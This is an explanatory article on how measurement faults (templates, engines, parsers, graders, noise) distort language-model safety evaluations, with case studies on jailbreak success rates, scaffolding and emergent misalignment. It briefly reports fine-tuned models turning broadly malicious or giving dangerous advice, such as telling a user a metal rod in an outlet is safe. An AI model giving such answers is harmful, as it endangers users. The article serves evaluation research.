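# Making safety evaluations of language models trustworthy: sentinel sets, grader audits and frozen manifests

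## From a model's answer to a reported result

A safety evaluation tests how a language model responds to prompts that invite it to cause harm or break its developer's rules. The prompt may be an openly dangerous request, or it may contain a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past the model's training to refuse. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations on new models, and academic researchers use them to compare attacks and defences. The reported result is usually a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests the model carried out, or a gap between two percentages.

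That number depends on the model and on every step between the model and the number. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains the finished model further on its own dataset, and reports that this raised harmful compliance by 4.5 percentage points. The original and fine-tuned models are the two *arms* of the experiment, the conditions it compares. The 4.5 points may reflect a real change in behaviour, or they may be a *spurious effect*, a difference between arms that comes from the measurement and not from the models' behaviour.

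### Following one prompt

Every answer in the team's experiment passes through the same chain:

item → prompt template → endpoint and decoding settings → raw answer → parser → grader → aggregate score → difference between arms

An *item* is a prompt, such as a request for an email that impersonates a bank, together with the rule for scoring the reply. The set of items can shrink or change without notice. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found published evaluations that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts from larger collections, often with poor or no documentation of the selection.

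The team wraps each request in a *prompt template*, which adds the markers that the model's input format requires around a user's turn and often a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Updating a software library can change the default template, and the team's own code won't show the change. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The attack succeeded on 77% of prompts with Meta's recommended template, 85% with the default template of a popular library and 47% with no system prompt.

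The wrapped prompt goes to an *endpoint*, the served model that answers requests under a given name. A provider can change the model's weights, their numerical precision or the inference engine (the software that executes the model) without changing that name. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared engines on identical weights. For one small reasoning model, the choice of engine alone moved the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 points, about twice the imaginary team's whole effect. Their literature survey found that papers rarely report the engine. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports an overlap, noticed only after the run, between a model under test and the models the benchmark itself relied on. The next version will match models by checkpoint (the exact set of weights) instead of by serving name.

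Each request to the model includes decoding settings, which control how randomly it chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word) and how long its answer may run. A length limit carried over from another task can cut answers off before the part that matters. In an extreme example from mathematics, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) gave one model the same questions with a limit of 8 tokens and then 1,024, and recorded 0.08% and 93.18% correct. In a safety test, a tight limit could end a reply just after its opening disclaimer and make a harmful answer look like a refusal.

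The *raw answer* is whatever comes back when a test question is sent to the model. A results file can contain error messages, empty replies and text from a provider's content filter alongside the model's own words, and a team that keeps only final verdicts cannot find them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a paper on choosing the right dictionary meaning of a word, describes a test harness that saves every raw answer and recomputes each published accuracy from the saved files.

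A *parser* then extracts the text to score, such as the final answer without the reasoning before it, or the one-word verdict in a grader's longer reply. A small edit to the parser's search pattern can make it drop some replies and misread others. Verma ran three plausible extraction rules on the same fixed set of mathematics answers and got accuracies of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

The *grader* is the rule, classifier, language model or person that turns the answer into a verdict. Papers usually call a language-model grader a "judge", and its instructions are as much a part of it as its weights. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark on professional ethics, defines a judge as a model, a prompt template and a declared list of fields. A team that edits the prompt therefore has a new grader, even if it keeps the old name. Beyer and colleagues compared two common graders on more than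 five million answers and found that their results diverged by up to 24% depending on the tested model and up to 25% depending on the attack.

Next, evaluators have to combine the verdicts into one *aggregate score*. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, call the table of verdicts a response matrix, with a row for each system and a column for each item. Papers can easily leave out how they reduce this table to one score, especially when each prompt gets several attempts. Suppose one success in fifty attempts counts as a success for the prompt, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. If its errors are independent, about 64% of prompts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) will count as successes for the attacker even if the model never complied. Beyer and colleagues warn that grader error inflates the scores of attacks with many attempts in this way. In *Concerns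 in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

Finally, the team subtracts one arm's score from the other's. This removes any error that adds the same amount to both scores, which is a strength of comparative experiments. But if the fine-tuned model ran a week later, on another engine or under another length limit, the difference also includes any effect of those changes.

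### Error, noise and drift

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful, and *specificity* is the share of truly harmless answers that it labels harmless. Suppose 40 of 200 answers are harmful. A grader with 90% sensitivity catches 36 of them, and with 95% specificity it also flags 8 of the 160 harmless ones. It reports 44 harmful answers, or 22%, where the truth is 20%, and that near agreement hides twelve wrong verdicts. (The word "truly" leans on some agreed standard, usually human labels, and people disagree about harm too.)

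Repeated runs of an unchanged setup will produce slightly different results. The *noise floor* is the size of that difference. When Verma reran the same prompts on unchanged software, 0.86% of the texts changed. After a switch of the engine's attention backend (the code that performs one of the model's core computations), about 52% changed. The first figure is needed to interpret the second. Both figures count changed texts, but a changed text can still receive the same verdict, so a claim about harmful compliance needs a noise floor measured in verdicts or scores.

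*Drift* is a change over time in the tested model or the grader while its name stays the same. Li (2026) explains in *Who Drifted* that when a company monitors its product with a language-model grader and the average score falls, the company cannot tell from the score alone whether the product got worse or the grader got harsher. Educational testers faced the problem earlier. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* uses "rater drift" for shifts in human markers' habits between test sessions, and "item drift" for changes in the characteristics of questions, for example because of exposure.

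A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures the right thing. Truong and Koyejo treat reliability as a matter of signal versus noise, and validity as whether an evaluation measures what its makers claim. A rule that searches answers for phrases of refusal is about as reliable as a grader can be, since it always returns the same verdict on the same text, but rerunning it cannot show whether that verdict is right. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that repeated use of unaltered harmful requests scored 100% success under such a rule, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and roughly 42% in an informal manual review.

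### Three practices and where they come from

A *sentinel set* is a fixed group of items with known answers that a team scores repeatedly to catch unnoticed changes in a measurement. In Li's version, an "anchor set", the items have human labels and the current grader scores them at regular intervals. The product under test is not involved, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the labels changes, the grader must have changed. Medical laboratories have used the same principle for decades. Walter Shewhart proposed control charts for factories in 1931, and *A novel use for Levey-Jennings charts in prenatal molecular diagnosis* recounts that Levey and Jennings recommended them for clinical laboratories. Laboratories now run control samples with known target values every day alongside patients' samples, according to *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch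 and Mueller, 2024).

The word "anchor" comes from educational testing, where anchor items are questions shared between test forms so that results from different forms can be placed on one scale. For example, the documentation for *autopsych*, a software tool for test analysis, describes two 40-question numeracy tests for different school years with 10 questions in common. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* that anchors can lose their usefulness once they leak. Sentinel prompts could lose theirs in the same way if they end up in a model's training data.

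In a *cross-evaluator audit*, a team scores the same answers with independent graders and checks whether the verdicts, and the conclusion drawn from them, agree. The audit is meant to find errors peculiar to one grader, which repeating the scoring with that grader will not expose. Large essay-scoring projects have long checked their human graders. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes one such project, in which raters studied anchor responses for each score level and had to reach 70% accuracy on at least one of two ten-response sets before they could start. Team leaders then monitored their work. Laboratories also use external checks. Plebani (2022), in *Internal quality control and external quality assurance*, treats these two activities as the main tools of the field, and Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *Internal quality control*, count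 blind samples among the defining features of external quality assurance.

A *frozen manifest* is a dated, hashed record of everything that defines an evaluation, fixed before anyone sees results. (A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so editing the file changes the hash.) It guards against a team making or changing choices after seeing the results. The precedent is clinical trial registration. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, explains that registration is needed because whole trials went unpublished and researchers reported outcomes selectively. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would consider only trials registered before the first participant enrolled. *The ICMJE and URM* records that ongoing trials had until September 2005 to register. Compliance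 is still incomplete two decades later, and *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* calls for stronger enforcement.

Some language-model researchers now freeze their test protocols in advance. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) prints a table of dated protocols, most with a hash, including tests that found nothing and one that never ran. *TenetBench* acknowledges a drawback of freezing, which is that a mistake in a frozen grader prompt can't be corrected until the campaign ends.

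### "Hardening" as a name for the work

"Measurement hardening" is not a settled term, and related terms are also used loosely. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses "frozen manifest" only for the file that divides items into development and test sets. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) calls its sentinel set an "audit set". The "outcome-blind human audit" in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) is a review of 690 test stimuli by two people who had not seen the models' results. Searching for any one of these terms will therefore miss much of the relevant work.

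Verma's use of the word "hardening" is the closest. After a first round of measurements on open models, Verma put the main claims through five "hardening stages", each designed to check a different way the claims could be wrong.

| Stage | Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | A headline number does not repeat | Of five quantities, two held, one grew, one shrank and one proved unstable |
| H2 | A pattern belongs to one model family | A 56-point gap between two ways of scoring multiple-choice answers was 12.6 points on Llama and 1.6 on Mistral |
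| H3 | A short length limit distorts the result | The text differences between attention backends persisted at 52 to 55% under a longer limit |
| H4 | The compared models ran on different engines | A claimed speed gain did not survive a rerun on the same engine |
| H5 | The method leaves out realistic conditions | New tests added randomly timed requests and a harder long-text task |

H4 is the most instructive for anyone comparing two arms. In the earlier figures, Qwen3.5-9B, which has a hybrid attention design, appeared faster than the conventional Qwen3-8B, but the two had run on different engines. When both ran on the same version of the same engine, Qwen3-8B had 2.65 to 5.16 times the throughput of Qwen3.5-9B, depending on input length.

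Verma's programme is a useful pattern to follow but is clearly limited as evidence. It concerns speed, accuracy and reproducibility, not safety, and Verma carried out both the original measurements and the reruns. None of the five stages compares graders, although grading is the step where a safety evaluation depends most on judgement.

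## How a measurement fault becomes a false safety finding

Grader error alone can produce the imaginary team's 4.5-point rise. The team sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to the original and fine-tuned models. Each model gives a truly harmful answer to 100 of them, so fine-tuning leaves the true harmful rate at 10%. The grader's sensitivity is 75% for both models, but its specificity is 95% on the original model's answers and only 90% on the fine-tuned model's.

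### The arithmetic of a false rise

With p for the true harmful rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the formula for the grader's result is:

observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 100 × 0.75 = 75 | 100 × 0.75 = 75 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 900 × 0.05 = 45 | 900 × 0.10 = 90 |
| Reported as harmful | 120 (12.0%) | 165 (16.5%) |

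To see whether chance could explain the rise, the team computes the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if the team drew fresh requests. Here it is √(0.120 × 0.880 / 1,000 + 0.165 × 0.835 / 1,000), or about 1.56 points. The rise is therefore about 2.9 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 7.6 points, and most reviewers would accept it as statistically significant. (The formula treats the arms as independent samples. Both models answered the same requests, so a paired analysis would usually give a narrower interval and make the false result look stronger still.)

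Collecting more data makes this worse. With 100 requests per arm, the expected gap is the same 4.5 points but the standard error is 4.9, so most such experiments would find no statistically significant difference. With 10,000 requests per arm, the standard error shrinks to 0.5 and the expected gap is about nine standard errors. Researchers who run the larger study are therefore more likely to publish the false rise, and they will be more certain of it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out that in product evaluations too, if a language-model grader scores the two arms differently, adding tasks only makes the biased estimate more precise.

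The example uses a difference in specificity because most of the answers are harmless, so errors on harmless answers affect the result most. When the true rate p and the sensitivity are the same in both arms, the measured rates differ by (1 − p) × (difference in specificity), which is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. A 5-point difference in sensitivity would have changed the result by only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones nine to one. Much the same applies to any model that refuses most harmful requests.

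A bad grader does less harm if it is equally bad in both arms. With 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity throughout, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1), or 0.70, so a true rise of 10 points would appear as 7 and a true difference of zero would still appear as zero. Schultzberg shows that *differential grader error*, meaning error rates that differ between the arms, can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the fine-tuning had really cut harmful answers from 10% to 6%. The grader in the example would flag 13.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers as harmful, and the team would announce a rise of 1.9 points. If the two specificities were swapped, a real increase from 10% to 16.4% would appear as no change.

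Two quite different histories could lie behind the example:

- (a) The grader changed between arms. The team scored the original model's answers, the provider then updated the model behind the grader, and the fine-tuned model's answers met a stricter version.
- (b) The grader stayed the same, but the fine-tuned model words its refusals differently. Perhaps it now explains how a phishing email works before declining to write one, and the grader counts the explanation as help.

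Both give exactly 120 and 165, so nobody can tell from the totals which one happened.

### A safety loss that began with missing answer options

Published cases are messier, partly because one study can contain several faults. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether models stay as safe when developers wrap them in a scaffold, software that manages a model's work, for example by splitting up a task or asking for a second opinion. Six models, as their providers served them in February 2026, each answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions came from BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a sycophancy set (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench (telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous). Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, collected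 62,808 records and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

Two of the scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). In map-reduce, a first call to the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the results. The drop could easily be reported as evidence that delegating work in this way makes models less safe.

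BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy set are multiple-choice tests. When Gringras logged what each call received in a sample of runs, the answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The final call received the full question again, but it built on answers that the workers had written without the options. On BBQ, the right answer is often the option stating that the passage doesn't give the answer, and a worker that never receives that option has to produce it unprompted.

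The study then put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. For Claude Opus 4.6, map-reduce had reduced the number of safe answers from 189 to 157, and restoring the options raised it to 186, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 66%, Mistral Large 2 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 Maverick none. Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the losses. On a similar set of questions, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning with the options in place changed scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by between 5.5 and 30 points.

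Lost options account for most of the drop in three models, less than half in a fourth and apparently none in a fifth. These estimates are approximate because the repaired prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which is a second change, and the rerun left out the sycophancy and refusal questions. The 7.3-point drop is still real. As Gringras notes, anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold will get the lower score. But not all of it can be read as a weakening of the models' values, because part of it came from asking the workers a different question.

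The pooled figure also masks large differences between benchmarks and between models. Under map-reduce, the TruthfulQA score fell by 19.3 points while the refusal score rose by 8.4. On sycophancy, the pooled change was only +0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better.

Some of the remaining loss depends on how the analyst treats unreadable answers. The parser failed on 0.3% of Opus 4.6's direct answers to the multiple-choice questions and on 5.7% of its map-reduce answers. Opus lost 14.7 points under map-reduce if the analyst counts these failures as unsafe, and 10.7 if the analyst drops them. For Gemini 3 Pro under ReAct, the scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, the same choice determines whether the result is a loss of 1.6 points or a gain of 0.6. Neither rule is clearly right, because an unreadable answer is a failure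 for somebody running a product but is little evidence of whether the model is biased.

### The same questions in two formats

Because of the missing options, Gringras ran a second experiment, which gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Two of the five question sets, the general knowledge test MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI, were controls with no safety content. Gringras had registered the AI questions as a test of sycophancy, but kept them as a control after realising that they didn't measure it.

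| Question set | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI facts (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On sycophancy the format even changed the winner. GPT-5.2 did best in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 did best in open-ended form.

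An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave the multiple-choice score on BBQ as 83.0%, which made the gap 16.2 points. The October 2026 version of the paper gives 94.3%, which makes the gap less than a third as large. The gap still has the same sign in all five models, but anyone who cites the post's figure overstates the size of the effect.

A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the format and the grader changed together. The higher open-ended scores could therefore reflect a lenient grader. The post uses two controls to test this explanation. A generally lenient grader would have raised the control scores too, but one stayed flat and the other fell.

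That answer is weaker than it looks, and the paper's claims are more cautious than the post's. The grader used separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient about bias or sycophancy and strict about facts. The AI-facts control had only 10 questions, so its confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points. A few MMLU questions still referred to options that the open-ended version no longer showed. Removing them shrinks the multiple-choice advantage in the direct condition from 8.8 points to 6.0. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but a language model did the auditing. The controls do rule out a grader that is lenient about everything. Gringras acknowledges that going further would require people to re-score the open-ended answers without knowing which model wrote them.

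Comparisons can also go wrong within a single format. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) varied the prompt template, decoding settings, number of worked examples and scoring method for three small open models. These changes alone could produce all six possible rankings of the models on XSTest. The study also ran one model on BBQ through three popular evaluation packages with nominally identical settings, and the scores spanned 22.7 points. The packages were scoring different things under the same name. For example, one compared the probabilities of full answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A, B and C. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, making them much smaller than those in the scaffolding study, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

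### Bugs that looked like discoveries

In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on the AI-facts questions. The parser had a fallback rule that accepted any standalone capital letter as the model's answer. One framework tended to reply with just a letter, while the other's replies averaged 765 characters. When one of these longer replies began "I can determine that...", the parser recorded the answer as "I". Once the rule accepted only valid option letters, the gap fell to 15 points, which Gringras also attributes to response formatting.

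This resembles the second history behind the invented example. The same scoring rule applied to both frameworks, but it failed mainly on the style of one. A parsing choice in the main study shows the same pattern. Llama 4 tends to write out its reasoning and mention several options before settling on one. Scoring its last answer instead of its first raised its BBQ accuracy in one condition from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the same change made no material difference to the other models.

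A second bug in the side test produced a false result that was, if anything, more persuasive. The code that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, so no model could choose "unknown". Across four models and three frameworks, not one answer was "unknown", which made it look as if the frameworks had caused every model to draw biased conclusions.

Gringras repeated the analysis under hundreds of combinations of reasonable choices to guard against fragile results. This did not catch the parser bug, because every combination started from existing scores. Reading the prompts and raw answers side by side revealed the bug. Both false results also had a plausible explanation, which makes this kind of error dangerous. Researchers tend to check a surprising number they can't explain, but may publish it unchecked if agent frameworks seem to explain it.

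The choice of grader mattered just as much. An early version of the paper identified refusals by keyword search instead of using a language model, as the registered plan specified. The two methods agreed poorly on the same 11,622 answers, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Gringras scored five exploratory findings with both methods, only one was similar under the two.

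- A 28.6-point collapse in a measure of agreement disappeared entirely.
- DeepSeek's apparent 14.2-point softening on borderline requests became a 3.6-point shift in the opposite direction.
- The share of sub-calls that seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- A distinction between three types of safety behaviour held up only in part.

The post says that keyword scoring would have manufactured or reversed all five findings. The paper's comparison supports this for four, including findings that were overstated or only partly held. According to the post, keyword rules flagged long, explanatory refusals as partial compliance, much like the phishing example above.

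The keyword results are clearly unsafe to publish, but the language model's verdicts that replaced them have not yet been checked against human judgement. A second language model agreed with the first on 94.7% of the responses both had graded for refusal, which is reassuring. However, when a third, GPT-5.2, re-scored a sample from every benchmark, its kappa with the original verdicts on the refusal questions was only 0.49. That sample was small and skewed towards longer answers.

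One error came from testing the wrong model. The post listed Gemini as by far the most sycophantic of the six models, resisting the user's opinion only 6.0% of the time. The paper discards all 2,000 of Gemini's sycophancy records because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro. Without those records, the average rate of resistance under direct prompting rises from 29.2% to 33.8%. A sound grader could not have caught the error, since the answers really were sycophantic.

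Gringras discloses a conflict of interest in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test pipeline and was also one of the six models tested. It was the second grader too, and graded some of its own answers. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, which is still far more than chance would explain. The small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. This check cannot detect subtler advantages, such as prompt layouts or parsing rules that suit Opus because it helped write them. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a pipeline built on another model.

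The paper is the most useful of the cases here because it documents these problems so fully. Most of the errors were found because the raw records still existed and readers could compare the final analysis with the registered plan.

### Fiction that a grader took for malice

Fine-tuning can change a model's style as well as its behaviour, and a grader may confuse the two. This is a particular risk in research on *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In the original 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

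*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post about a class project at Georgia Tech, looked for the same effect after training on ordinary data. The students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on datasets covering medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. They asked each version 48 questions from the original research, 15 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers using the original grading instructions. Several of the harmless datasets appeared to produce misaligned models.

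When the students read the flagged answers, they found many that did not belong among them. The model trained on stories had kept writing stories. When an untrained swimmer asked whether it was safe to try out borrowed scuba gear in the ocean, it produced a long, surreal monologue about villa keys, sunbathing sharks and the politics of diving certificates. Models trained on structured output answered ordinary questions with database queries or JSON, a data format, and the grader marked those answers down too. The customer-support model told a user that it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which the students attributed to ignorance rather than hostility.

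The post therefore distinguishes between bad answers on the subject of the training data, training habits that spill over into unrelated questions, and a general shift towards a hostile or anti-human character. It argues that only the general shift should be called emergent misalignment. The students described each training dataset to the grader and told it to count only that shift. All the measured rates fell, leaving what the post calls trace amounts for the finance and fiction models on certain types of question.

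Whether the first grader was wrong depends on how its verdicts are used. The scuba monologue encourages an untrained diver in places, and the outlet advice could kill somebody, so a company deciding whether to release either model should count both answers as failures. But a researcher should not count them as evidence that story-writing data gave the model a malicious character.

The repair gives each model a slightly different grader, because the new instructions describe that model's training data. Measured differences between the models may therefore partly reflect differences between the instructions. A grader told that a model was trained on fiction might also excuse an answer it would otherwise have flagged. The students judged that the new instructions work by reading samples themselves, without independent labels.

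According to a commenter who had worked on the original paper's grader instructions, a researcher can show that emergent misalignment exists by reading the flagged answers and finding some clear cases, and reporting 15% where the truth is 5% does limited damage. But to claim that one model has *more* of it than another, the researcher has to make sure that the difference isn't just spillover from the training data. The original instructions guarded against one kind of spillover by telling the grader to set aside answers consisting of irrelevant Python code, which models trained on code sometimes produce for no reason. That safeguard suited the models in the first study but didn't help with a model that had learned to tell stories.

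### A verdict on six per cent of the text

A grader can also misjudge an answer because it receives only part of it. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) evaluated SharpInsight, a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that their own team operates. Its reports can exceed ten thousand characters. To save money, they gave graders in the first round only the beginning and end of long answers. An audit later found that the graders had received about 6% of the typical report.

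The graders answered yes-or-no questions about each report, and the score was the share of questions it passed. At first they received only the opening and conclusion of each report. When they read 20 of the reports in full, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Nearly all of the drop came from the question of whether the report was free of internal contradictions. About 90% of the reports passed that question on the shortened text, but only one in 20 passed on the full text, because graders could not detect contradictions that involved the missing pages until they read the whole report.

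Shortening the text probably caused errors in the other direction too. Only 38% of the shortened reports seemed to cover every part of the user's request, compared with 89% of those read in full. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different sets of reports and two graders did not agree well enough on this question for it to count towards the score. Still, a grader would plausibly mark a section as missing if it had been cut from the text.

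Agreement between graders did not reveal the fault. Ren and Ahn had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answer the questions independently, and their scores were highly consistent. But both models were working mostly from shortened text, and graders that are missing the same information can still agree.

This was not a safety test, and 20 reports from one product are a small sample, but the same fault could easily distort a safety test. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model more talkative and the grading software cuts every answer at a fixed length. The grader sees the original model's short answers in full but misses the second half of the fine-tuned model's answers, including any harmful instructions there, so the fine-tuned model would look safer because it wrote more. Ren and Ahn faced a version of this problem because their agent also gives short answers that needed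 no cutting, so they declined to rank its modes by score.

Their audit caught a keyword error much like the stray "I" in the scaffolding study. A rule that searched for the Chinese word for "human" (人工) also matched "artificial intelligence" (人工智能), which begins with the same two characters. These false matches made up 87% of the rule's hits.

### From fault to symptom

In most of these cases, the fault produced an ordinary-looking score or gap, and somebody had to read the prompts, answers or logs to find the cause.

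| Fault | Visible symptom | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The grader changes between arms, or reacts to one arm's wording | Harmful answers rise from 12.0% to 16.5% while behaviour stays the same | Invented example |
| Answer options go missing on the way to the model | A scaffold appears to cost 7.3 points of safety | Gringras |
| Unreadable answers cluster in one arm | One model's loss is 14.7 or 10.7 points, depending on how the analyst counts them | Gringras |
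| The parser mistakes an ordinary word for an answer | Two agent frameworks differ by 48 points | Gringras |
| Keywords stand in for a judgement about refusal | Effects appear, grow or change sign | Gringras |
| An older model answers under the new model's name | One model looks exceptionally sycophantic | Gringras |
| Packages score different things under one benchmark's name | One model's BBQ scores span 22.7 points | Li and colleagues |
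| The grader counts a style learned in training as malice | Harmless training data seems to corrupt a model | *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* |
| The grader receives only part of the answer | About 90% of reports pass a consistency check that 5% pass on a full reading | Ren and Ahn |

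## Measuring the noise before setting a threshold

Before the imaginary team can interpret a 4.5-point rise, it needs to know how much its score varies when nobody has changed anything. It can measure this in a *pilot*, a small trial before the main experiment that repeats the same measurement several times.

### Running the pilot

The team needs only one arm for this. It sends its 1,000 requests to the original model, saves and grades the answers, and then repeats parts of the process.

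| Repeat | Possible causes of a changed verdict |
|---|---|
| Grade the saved answers again | The grader alone |
| Resend the requests within the hour | The grader, random sampling of the answers, the serving system |
| Resend them the next day | The same three, plus anything that changed overnight |
| Resend them while the server is busy | The same three, plus the effect of the heavier traffic |

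The next-day result means little without the within-hour result. If 6% of verdicts change overnight, the team might suspect that the provider has updated the model, but not if 6% also change within the hour.

For each repeat, the team should count the changed texts and changed verdicts and record how far the overall score moved. Suppose that resending the requests changes 60 of the 1,000 verdicts (6%), 33 from harmless to harmful and 27 the other way. The score moves by only 0.6 points because most of the changes cancel out. If each change is equally likely to go in either direction, the score will typically move by about √60, or 8 verdicts, which is 0.8 points. A gap of 4.5 points is more than five times that, so rerun noise is unlikely to explain it, though it could easily explain a 1-point gap.

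However, this pilot would not expose a grader that is too strict about the fine-tuned model's wording, since rerunning the grader repeats its errors.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much safety labels vary across repeated runs, using 876 harmful prompts and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls the randomness of decoding, and at zero a model always takes the most probable token. The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature zero, the range was still 4.9% to 12.0%. For one of the models, grader noise alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose label changed at temperature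 zero.

These rates count any change among five runs, including a move from refusal to partial help, so they are higher than a team would find by comparing two runs on a yes-or-no question. Instability also varied by subject. Of 112 copyright-related prompts, 89% were unstable by Larsen's definition (fewer than 16 of 20 answers sharing a label), compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A pilot should therefore use the same mix of requests as the main experiment, because a pilot of only obviously dangerous requests would probably underestimate the noise.

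### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

A model often produces different text from the same prompt, even when it always takes the most probable token. The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

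To save time, a server processes requests that arrive together as a batch. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, known as *kernels*, may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which someone sending a request can't control or see. The arithmetic need not be random. Thinking Machines Lab explains that a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers.

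The resulting differences are tiny, and the model usually still picks the same token. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that different token. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

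The company then switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two such setups. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on getting repeatable output with less overhead, calls these kernels a poor fit for real serving systems and suggests this may be why repeatable output is used mainly for debugging and verification.

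Setting a random seed does not solve the problem either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed fixes the random choice of tokens but not the server's arithmetic, which can still vary. Prefix caching, in which a server reuses its earlier computation for the opening of a prompt, can also change answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this could happen even when each request ran alone, without other people's traffic. A pilot that repeats a request can cause the same effect, since the server may reuse the first copy's cached opening when it processes the second.

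*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs on several types of processor. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The noise in a safety test should therefore be greatest on borderline requests, where refusal and compliance are both fairly likely, and Larsen's copyright prompts fit that pattern.

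### Which errors shrink with more items

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes *prediction noise*, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which comes from having tested one set of questions instead of another equally good set. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise, while adding questions reduces both.

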